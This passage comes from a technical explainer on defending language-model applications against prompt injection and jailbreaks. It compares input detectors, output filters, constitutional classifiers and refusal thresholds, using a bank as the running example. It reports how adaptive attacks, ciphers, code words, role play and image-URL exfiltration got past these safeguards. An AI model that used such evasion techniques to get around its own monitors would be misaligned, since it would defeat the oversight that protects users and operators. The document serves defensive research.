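Attackers can vary the spelling of a listed phrase, so the software first normalises the text. It converts capitals to lower case, replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, deletes invisible characters and may decode common encodings. A rule can flag the white type on a white background in the contractor's letter only if it runs before the application extracts the text, because extraction discards the colour.

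A filter that looks for listed attack phrases misses any paraphrase that isn't on the list, and it blocks harmless text that quotes a listed phrase, such as an article about prompt injection. A short list could still catch many crude attacks, since most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages came from a few dozen templates.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The filter runs the text through a model and records the probability that the model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. For a text x of n tokens:

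PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Smooth prose scores low because each word follows plausibly from the last, and a string of random characters scores high. The filter blocks anything above a chosen threshold.

The obvious targets for detection are the gibberish strings that automated searches produce. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. One scores the whole prompt, and the other scores it in short windows so that a long, ordinary request can't hide a burst of gibberish by lowering the average. The standard search had trouble finding strings that were both fluent and effective. When the researchers added low perplexity to the search's goal, the attacks almost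 always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.

Fluent attacks defeat both versions because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not what the text asks for. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes a search that produces readable attack strings. Their perplexity was 12, while the median for normal user prompts was 126, which means the attacks were more predictable than most normal prompts. A filter strict enough to cut their success rate below 60% would have blocked more than 90% of harmless prompts. A person can get the same advantage without a search by writing a jailbreak as a short story.

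Harmless inputs differ widely in perplexity. A customer's list of account numbers, for example, is much harder to predict than a standard letter. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) concluded that any perplexity threshold would cause either many false alarms or many missed attacks. In its tests, one automated attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 examples. The paper recommends perplexity filters only in combination with other defences.

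### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns to recognise attacks from examples. Developers usually start with a model in the BERT family, small language models suited to sorting text, and train it on harmless prompts mixed with known jailbreaks and injections. The classifier then scores new text by how much it resembles an attack. Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are all built this way. Google's Model Armor is a commercial service with an unpublished design. The version of Prompt Guard 2 in the tests below has 86 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model, so each check takes little computing power.

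Nasr and colleagues tested all four on AgentDojo, using both its ready-made injection and their own adaptive search, which received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The last column counts only cases where the search succeeded.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Ready-made attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts before success |
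|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The adaptive search succeeded in at least 90% of cases against three of the detectors and in 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard did better when protecting GPT-5 Mini, a more resistant model, where the search succeeded in 49% of cases, compared with 75% with no detector.

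The first column matters as much to a bank as the others. The agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as it did without a detector. Prompt Guard 2 barely interfered with ordinary work, but it stopped few of the ready-made injections. Protect AI's detector sometimes removed the secret that the attacker wanted to steal, because it mistook the secret for an attack. The researchers left those cases out of its score.

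Ma and colleagues found a similar drawback. With PIGuard or Protect AI's detector in place, every model they tested completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters also removed harmless content that the agent needed. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted false alarms directly and found that a small classifier of this type stopped about 62% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

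Prompt Guard 2 interferes little with ordinary work, which looks like an improvement on its predecessor. In tests reported in *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the first Prompt Guard flagged between 60% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. It caught every attack in one of those tests, but a detector that flags nearly everything could do the same.

The weaker attacker in AutoDojo also got past these filters. On GPT-4o-mini, its success rate was 28.0% against PIGuard and 15.4% against Protect AI's detector, compared with 0% and 7.2% for the ready-made attack. On the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate against PIGuard was 4.6%.

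Vague requests made attacks easier both on the unprotected agent and with PIGuard in place. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything, and in 54.2% of the 24 cases where the request left the choice of action to outside text.

### A second language model as judge

The application can instead ask another language model to say, yes or no, whether the text contains injected instructions. This takes no training, and a capable model can recognise paraphrases and translations that a word list would miss. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) benchmarked detectors and found that most, including perplexity filters, missed many attacks. A language model used this way was one of two exceptions.

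The false alarm rate depends heavily on which model acts as the judge. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Mistral 7B, a small open model, flagged 89 to 100% of clean texts when asked this question. Zhu and colleagues used the much larger GPT-4o on AgentDojo and recorded no false alarms on harmless tasks.

GPT-4o, acting as the judge, still missed at least 21% of the attacks. Zhu and colleagues inferred this minimum from the attacked tasks that the agent completed, since the application ended the run whenever the judge raised an alarm. Most of the missed injections did not influence the agent. Across four ready-made attacks, the average success rate was 1.3% with the judge and 16.1% without it.

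However, ending the run reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 69% to 21%, because the judge also stopped runs in which the agent would have ignored the injection. At the bank, one hostile sentence in the letter would leave the customer without an answer about her loan.

A judge also reads the hostile text, so an attacker can aim an injection at the judge as well as at the assistant. Nasr and colleagues did not test a general-purpose model as a judge, and the 1.3% comes from fixed attacks, so the rate may not stay that low against an attacker who adapts.

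### Probes inside the answering model

A probe uses the numbers that the answering model computes while it processes the text. Let h be the list of activations at one layer of the model. The simplest probe calculates:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ converts w·h + b into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is an attack. The model already computes h, so the probe adds very little computation.

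Probes, which are classifiers that read the answering model's activations, may catch disguised requests that a separate small classifier misses. If the answering model can decode such a request, its activations may reflect the decoded meaning, while the small classifier might detect only an odd string. Ye and colleagues used a probe to measure role confusion, and planted commands succeeded far more often when the probe classified them as user text. A detector could therefore flag any tool output that the model represents as a user's request.

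It is less clear how well a probe would withstand an adaptive attacker, because Nasr and colleagues did not include one among the twelve defences they tested. The most similar defence was circuit breakers, which also depend on internal representations, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it every time. That result may not apply to probes, because circuit breakers change the answering model, while a probe only measures it.

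Most application developers can't use probes, because companies that rent out their models rarely expose activations. Probes are available mainly to the model's developer and to organisations that run open models themselves. Zhu and colleagues excluded a related method, which tracks the model's internal attention, from their comparison because most models used in agents are closed.

### DataSentinel's hidden task

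DataSentinel, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, uses a model's weakness to injections as an alarm. It gives a separate detection model a small dummy task followed by the untrusted text. The task is to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore everything after it. If k is the key, d the dummy task, x the text and g(d, x) the detection model's output, the rule is:

flag x if k does not appear in g(d, x)

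The detection model repeats the key when it reads a letter without an injection. If the letter contains an injection, the model may follow that instead and leave out the key. Following the injection triggers no action because the detection model has no tools. Using a new random key for each check would stop an attacker from writing the correct key into the letter.

Ordinary models are unreliable at this test because they sometimes ignore an injection and repeat the key. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be more easily hijacked. Training minimises:

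loss = β × ℓ(k, clean text) − ℓ(k, contaminated text)

Here ℓ is small when the model outputs the key, and β sets the weight given to false alarms. The model learns to repeat the key after clean text but not after an injection. Between rounds of training, the researchers generated new injections against the current version of the detector, so it didn't learn only from a fixed list.

In its developers' own tests, which used 35,700 contaminated texts and nine kinds of attack, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of attacks in any setting and raised almost no false alarms. Each check took about 1.6 seconds on one graphics processor, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to do its task. A version with a billion parameters took 0.7 seconds and was about as accurate.

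Liu and colleagues also found that DataSentinel can miss attacks when the attacker's task is the same type as the user's. In the worst case, where both tasks were to judge the sentiment of a text, it missed 87% of adaptive attacks. When the tasks match, the attacker needs only misleading data, not a competing instruction. A false account number in the contractor's invoice would probably pass the test too, because it would not distract a model from repeating a key.

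Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel against three adaptive attacks, and outside that blind spot it missed at most 6% of attempts. Nasr and colleagues then trained an attacking model that got past DataSentinel in every case they tested. They gave the attacking model the section of the DataSentinel paper that explains the method, and feedback on how close the detection model came to producing the key. They used two tasks, spam detection and sentiment analysis, and tried to make the main model do one when the user had asked for the other. The redirected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

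The attack's early attempts all failed. Then a few partly worked, and within a few more rounds the attack worked reliably. A team that had stopped testing early would have recorded the defence as successful.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness to a design in which the hidden task and the untrusted text share one context. It reports detection rates as low as 1.5%.

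### MELON's second run

MELON (Zhu et al.) tests the agent's behaviour instead of the text. It removes the user's request and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. If it does, the call probably came from the document, because a hijacked call depends mainly on the planted text rather than on what the user asked for.

At each step, MELON runs the agent twice. The normal run has the customer's request and everything the tools have returned. The masked run has the same tool results, but a neutral task, such as summarising the content, in place of the request. MELON then compares the tool calls from the two runs before the application executes any of them.

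In the bank's case, the normal run might produce a call to e-mail the customer's balance to a stranger. The masked run doesn't include a customer request for an e-mail, so if it produces the same call, the call must have come from the letter, and MELON stops the agent. With a letter that contains no injected instructions, the masked run should produce a summary and no tool calls.

The calls may differ in wording, so MELON turns a description of each one into a list of numbers and measures their similarity by the cosine:

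sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) ÷ ( |φ(c)| × |φ(h)| )

Here c is a call from the normal run, h is a call from the masked run and φ is the model that produces the numbers. A similarity above 0.8 triggers the alarm. For e-mails, MELON compares the recipient and ignores the message. It also keeps the masked run's earlier calls, because the normal run may do some of the user's work before the attacker's.

MELON raises an alarm only when a tool call in the masked run matches one in the normal run. Flagging every tool call in the masked run would be simpler, but it would also stop the agent when the normal run had ignored the injection, so fewer tasks would finish. On GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four ready-made attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%. Under attack, the agent completed 59% of user tasks with MELON, compared with 21% with the GPT-4o judge.

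The extra run roughly doubles the number of model calls. MELON also stopped 9 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are real risks and that blocking them should not count as an error. MELON would still block a customer's request to follow the instructions on a form.

MELON monitors only tool calls, so it misses attacks that work through the reply, such as persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. In one set of tests, 48 of the 66 attacks it missed were of this kind.

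#### The theoretical guarantee

Zhu and colleagues also offer a guarantee for a larger version that combines n masked runs, each with a different neutral task:

P(missed attack) ≤ exp( −2n(μ − θ)² )

Here μ is the average similarity expected when an attack is present, and θ is the alarm threshold for the combined score. With n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the formula gives a bound of about 0.03%, though the paper reports 0.018%.

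The bound holds only if the runs make their mistakes independently and μ stays above θ. But all the runs process the same hostile text, so they are likely to fail together. An attacker can also look for text that lowers μ. A hundred masked runs per step would be far too expensive for most applications.

#### Results against adaptive attackers

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no description of how MELON worked. The rate rose to 95% when they gave it MELON's paper and code. MELON's protection therefore depends partly on attackers not knowing its design, which is public.

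MELON may still slow attackers down. The online competition included one MELON scenario. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. Against GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. These comparisons are rough because different people took part in each challenge.

### Why adaptive attacks get through

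An injection can read like an ordinary business instruction. A dishonest contractor's letter might ask the bank to confirm a payment to his accountant, just as an honest contractor's would, but give a different address. A classifier that receives only the letter cannot tell which address is right. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful injections were neither obviously harmful nor clearly intended to override the user's request. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate letters.

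Like circuit breakers, filters for dangerous content don't solve prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that even a model that never produced forbidden content could still follow an injected instruction.

A small detector may also be unable to decode text that the larger model can, such as an encoded jailbreak. The bank could use a larger detector, but each check would cost more and take longer.

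Detectors are likely to miss the same attacks because developers train them on similar collections of known attacks, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1%. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

### What input detectors still stop

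Most injections that researchers have found on the public web use familiar phrases and make little attempt to hide their purpose. Input detectors are well suited to catching these, and Nasr and colleagues still recommend them as part of a wider defence because they are easy to add and block some opportunistic attacks. A bank should measure how many attacks a detector blocks in its own traffic, since Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor stopped few of AgentDojo's ready-made injections. It should also count false alarms, which can outnumber real detections when nearly all the letters it receives contain no injection.

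Detectors also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search took a median of 13 attempts without a detector and 21 to 46 with one of the four classifiers. Dozens of blocked uploads that mention the same contractor would give the bank's staff something to investigate. However, anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI's detector or PIGuard, so an attacker who guesses which one the bank uses can practise on a private copy and send only the version that passes.

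These detectors' results against adaptive attacks all come from prompt injection tests, so they don't measure how well an input filter would stop the fraudster who wants a phishing message. His request may look like harmless fiction until the model has written the message, which is one reason to check the answer as well.

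## Checking answers before the user sees them

If the fraudster's request gets past the input filter, the answer will still contain a phishing message that he can send. The bank's software can therefore check the answer first and show it only if it passes. The simplest check searches for text that must never leave the system, such as a password. Catching a phishing message requires a check based on what the text means.

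### Searching for known secrets

Suppose a developer has put a database password in the system prompt. A few lines of ordinary code can search every answer for the password and withhold any answer that contains it. An attacker may get the model to print the password, but the attacker's wording can't change how the search works.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared this filter with other common defences. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets and turned off its built-in safety filters. An attacking program, running on the same model, sent ten attacks per round and used the best of them and the replies to write the next ten. The researchers tested nine configurations: no defence, each of six defences alone, all six together, and all six except the output filter. They sent more than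 20,000 attacks in total.

The table shows how many rounds each single defence lasted before a near-complete leak, meaning a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

| Defence | Round of the near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the input with fixed rules and a second model | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Tags around the user's message | 84 |
| A ranking of instructions, written in the prompt | 247 |
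| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |

All four defences that relied on the model to protect itself failed, and so did the input screen. None had leaked that much after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much safer than they were. The instruction ranking existed only in the prompt, so its failure doesn't show how models trained to follow such a ranking would perform.

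Deep and colleagues then tested the output filter in six runs of 500 rounds each, three with the filter alone and three with all the other defences added, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. When they removed the filter and kept the other five defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored only 0.1. Combining the weaker defences therefore limited the damage but did not prevent leaks.

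Deep and colleagues found zero leaks, but they searched for them with the same kind of exact text search that the filter uses. If the model had encoded a password or spelled it out one character at a time, the filter would have let it through and the researchers would not have counted it. The test is therefore good evidence that the filter stops exact copies, but weak evidence that no secret got out. The researchers acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

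Filters that look for exact copies of protected text can miss altered copies. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that returned an empty answer whenever the output shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. It stopped every plain extraction attempt, even on GPT-4. When the attacker asked for the prompt in an altered form, the filter still protected a small model that was bad at following such instructions, but more capable models leaked more. GitHub Copilot has a filter that blocks long copies of its training code, and *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found that changing capitals or spacing was enough to get past it.

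Developers can extend the search to altered forms of the secret. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a secret-keeping contest in which one team also checked for changed capitals and letter-by-letter output. Each added rule covers one more disguise, and the attacker can pick another. A filter for a short secret can also block legitimate answers. If the bank's fraud check starts at transfers of 10,000, a filter for that number would block answers about any loan of the same amount.

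The bank should run the search on everything that leaves the application, including links and tool calls. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot sent stolen data out in the web address of an image, where a filter on the visible text would have missed it.

### Llama Guard and the move to meaning

The result for secret filters doesn't carry over to harmful knowledge. Code can search for a password because it has one spelling, but nobody can list every possible wording of a phishing message or of instructions for making a weapon. A phishing message, for example, can name any bank, give any excuse and appear in any language. Checking for harmful knowledge therefore requires a trained model, which will make mistakes that an attacker can look for.

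An early example is Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained this seven-billion-parameter language model to classify users' questions and assistants' answers separately. Existing moderation tools for online platforms enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish between the two. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The answer falls under criminal planning even though the question is harmless.

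Llama Guard's input includes the policy, written as a numbered list of forbidden categories. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the categories the text violates. The probability of the first word serves as a score, so an operator can choose how strict to be. In training, the researchers sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed its label to "safe". This taught the model to apply the list it was given instead of a memorised one. The bank could therefore add a category for promises to waive fees without retraining, though it would have to measure how well the new category worked.

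The researchers scored classifiers from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. On answers, Llama Guard scored 0.953 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.769. However, that test used Meta's categories and labels, which Llama Guard, unlike OpenAI's service, had been trained on. On prompts from OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service scored 0.856.

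Later versions of Llama Guard have not kept the lead. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) collected results for judging answers on six test sets, using a similar score out of 100. Llama Guard 3 averaged 70.5 and the larger Llama Guard 4 68.9, while WildGuard, an open classifier, averaged 81.4. Inan and colleagues also warned that prompt injection might alter Llama Guard's verdict, since Llama Guard is a language model too.

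### Written rules and synthetic examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) created training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. The permitted list is essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might block chemistry altogether.

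The researchers gave the rules to a language model that had no refusal training, and it wrote questions and answers for both lists. Software then translated these examples, reworded them and put them in the form of known jailbreaks. Another model wrote new attacks, including long conversations. The researchers added harmless conversations from contractors and trained two classifiers on the combined data, one for inputs and one for answers.

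*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier built on the same idea, contrasts this approach with the usual method of collecting texts first and then sorting them into broad categories. Writing the rules first lets developers generate harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. Developers can also move the boundary between harmful and harmless text by editing the rules and retraining, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes for Claude Fable 5.

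### Stopping an answer midway

Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a classifier checks only complete answers, the application must either make the user wait or risk showing harmful text. Sharma and colleagues therefore made the output classifier score the answer after every token. When the score passes a threshold, the application stops the answer.

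For an answer of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, training minimises:

L = λ × L_text + Σ BCE( y, p(harmful | t₁, …, t_k) ), summed over k = 1 to T

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimated probability p moves away from y. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability, and λ sets its weight. Minimizing the sum trains the classifier to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful.

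In use, one high score is enough to end an answer, even if later text would have shown it to be harmless. Training therefore shifts gradually from the score at each token to the highest score so far:

p_k = max( s₁, …, s_k )

where s_k is the score at token k. A brief false alarm early in a harmless answer then raises the loss at every later token, as it should, because it would have cost the user the rest of the answer.

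Scoring each token has drawbacks. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a streaming classifier must decide without seeing the rest of the answer. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning, which causes unstable decisions and false positives. It proposes checking each sentence as a whole and releasing it only after it passes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that in common training data, nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token. A classifier can do well on such data by judging only the question, but may miss an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

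The software around the classifier can also fail. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it appear that one participant had broken the system completely.

### Attack success, refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with automatically generated jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The attacks included techniques absent from the training data, but they did not adapt to the classifiers' decisions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports these results:

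| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Added refusals on ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The increase in refusals was measured over 5,000 conversations and amounts to about 19 extra refusals, which is too few to rule out chance. Refusals rose more than average on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would get more of these extra refusals than a typical user.

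#### The red-teaming programme

Before these automated tests, the researchers had paid people up to $15,000 per report to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a technique that, on its own, drew answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

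The prototype achieved this with settings that would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point rise in refusals therefore apply to different systems. These tests did not show that a single classifier both withstood months of human attack and barely increased refusals.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' attacks to measure each layer's effect. With safety training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that many no longer asked for anything harmful.

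Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the usual detail. Sharma and colleagues reply that making such a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This argument is reasonable for weapons, although real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. It doesn't address the bank's concern about phishing, because a fraudster needs only one good answer.

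#### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one succeeded in the first five days, but then four participants got it to answer all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case.

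Successful techniques included ciphers that hid the answer from the output classifier, role play, and harmless words used in place of the names of dangerous chemicals. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas the operator of a live service could retrain them after a bypass. Both conditions favoured the attackers, but a few thousand hours of public effort were still enough to defeat this version.

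### Judging the question and answer together

The ciphers and code words worked because the output classifier received only the answer. An answer about mixing food flavourings looks harmless unless the classifier also has the message in which the user made "flavouring" a code word for a chemical. Users could also get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful question across a long piece of harmless code and asking the model to reassemble it.

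Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker, some much more than others. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two of these disguises. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who keeps looking may find one that reduces accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the user's message first, then rechecks the conversation as the model writes its answer, so it always judges the answer in the context of the question. Testers found 2 serious bypasses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A bypass counted as serious if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The new design cost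 about 50% more to run because a larger model read every answer.

### The average cost of a two-stage check

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a strong classifier run on all of them would mostly process harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them.

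Let c₁ be the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of exchanges that the first passes on. Every exchange costs c₁, and a share f of them costs a further c₂, so the average cost is:

C = c₁ + f·c₂

The first classifier in this system cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ as the unit of cost:

C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

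The two-stage check therefore uses about 57% less compute than running the strong classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of the total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Sending less traffic to the second stage would save little, because the total would still be 0.333 at f = 0. Saving much more would require a first check that uses less compute.

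Cunningham and colleagues did this with a probe that reads the answering model's activations. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, c₁ is close to zero and the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic:

C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of 0.433, consistent with the paper's eightfold reduction. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

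The first check can afford false alarms, because they lead to a second check and not to a refusal. It can't afford to miss attacks, since the second classifier never receives an exchange that the first lets through. If the first check passes on a share d₁ of attacks and the second catches a share d₂ of those, the system catches:

D = d₁ × d₂

With d₁ = 98% and d₂ = 95%, for example, the system catches 93%. Lowering the first threshold raises d₁ but also raises f and therefore the cost. An operator under heavy attack would also pay more than average, because each exchange that reaches the second stage costs c₁ + c₂.

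#### Training the probe

A probe that judges unfinished answers has a particular training problem. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. If training demands the right label at every token, the probe learns to score that opening at about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm, and weighted the loss at each token by:

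w_k = exp(z_k ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z_j ÷ τ), summed over all scored tokens j

Here z_k is the averaged score at token k, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless without a penalty. A high score in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a large penalty.

The probe also makes somewhat different mistakes from a separate classifier. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts, the two together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of separate classifiers. The final system therefore uses the probe again in the second stage, giving it a weight of 0.55 and the stronger classifier a weight of 0.45.

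### Remaining failures

The table compares the four systems in Cunningham and colleagues' study.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
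| Two-stage check with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly costs much less to run, but its gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few bypasses. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts and about four in 198,000. They found two and one, respectively, and the difference could partly be luck. The systems also protected different models, though the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much.

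How much refusals improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, compared with the 0.38-point rise from January 2025. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two-stage check without the probe.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Their one serious bypass took 30 hours. Testing of the two-stage check without the probe had also found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the paid programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Better-equipped attackers may therefore still find a bypass after a bounty programme has found no universal jailbreak.

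All these tests concerned weapons capable of mass harm, whereas the bank needs to stop fraud. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the activities it lists as out of scope. The bank could run an open output classifier such as HaloGuard 2.0, whose English version has only 0.8 billion parameters, and train it on examples of phishing. But good phishing messages would be hard to detect because they closely resemble the bank's own security notices, which also ask customers to act quickly and include a link to log in.

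## Where to set the line between allowed and refused requests

A classifier strict enough to stop most phishing messages will also stop some of a bank's real security notices. Classifiers usually produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the application refuses a request. The bank will probably let some attacks through and turn away some honest customers wherever it sets the threshold.

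### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the bank's assistant receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. The classifier catches 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or about 9%. The general formula is:

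share of alarms that are real = t·π ÷ [ t·π + f·(1 − π) ]

Here π is the share of requests that are attacks (0.001), t is the share of attacks that the classifier catches (0.95), and f is the false positive rate (0.01).

Catching every attack would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because 1,000 real alarms among 10,990 is still about 9%. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% helps far more, because it leaves 999 false alarms, so about 49% of all alarms are real. Harmless requests outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so a small change in the false positive rate affects this share more than a large change in the detection rate.

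A test set can hide this problem. On a test of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, the original classifier raises 950 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are real. The share is high because attacks make up half of the test, compared with a thousandth of the bank's traffic.

The bank should therefore choose carefully what an alarm triggers. If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, 10,940 alarms take about 365 hours, compared with 65 hours at the lower false positive rate. If an alarm automatically suspends the account, and every request comes from a different person, the bank locks out more than ten honest customers for each attacker.

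### The trade-off curve

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Plotting t against f for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from a classifier that flags nothing (t = 0, f = 0) to one that flags everything (t = 1, f = 1). Changing the threshold moves the bank along the curve. To catch more attacks at the same false positive rate, the bank needs a better classifier, which has a higher curve.

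The curve shows which combinations are possible but doesn't show which is best. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if:

Δt × A × m > Δf × H × r

A is the number of attacks and H is the number of harmless requests. Δt and Δf are the increases in the two rates, m is the harm from a missed attack, and r is the harm from a needless refusal.

Suppose a lower threshold raises the catch rate from 95% to 98% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. In the bank's million requests, this stops 30 more attacks and refuses 8,991 more harmless requests, or about 300 for each extra attack. The bank might consider that too many if the attacks are requests for phishing messages, which a fraudster can get elsewhere. A developer worried about biological weapons might accept far more than 300 wrongly refused requests to stop one more attack.

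### Measuring needless refusals

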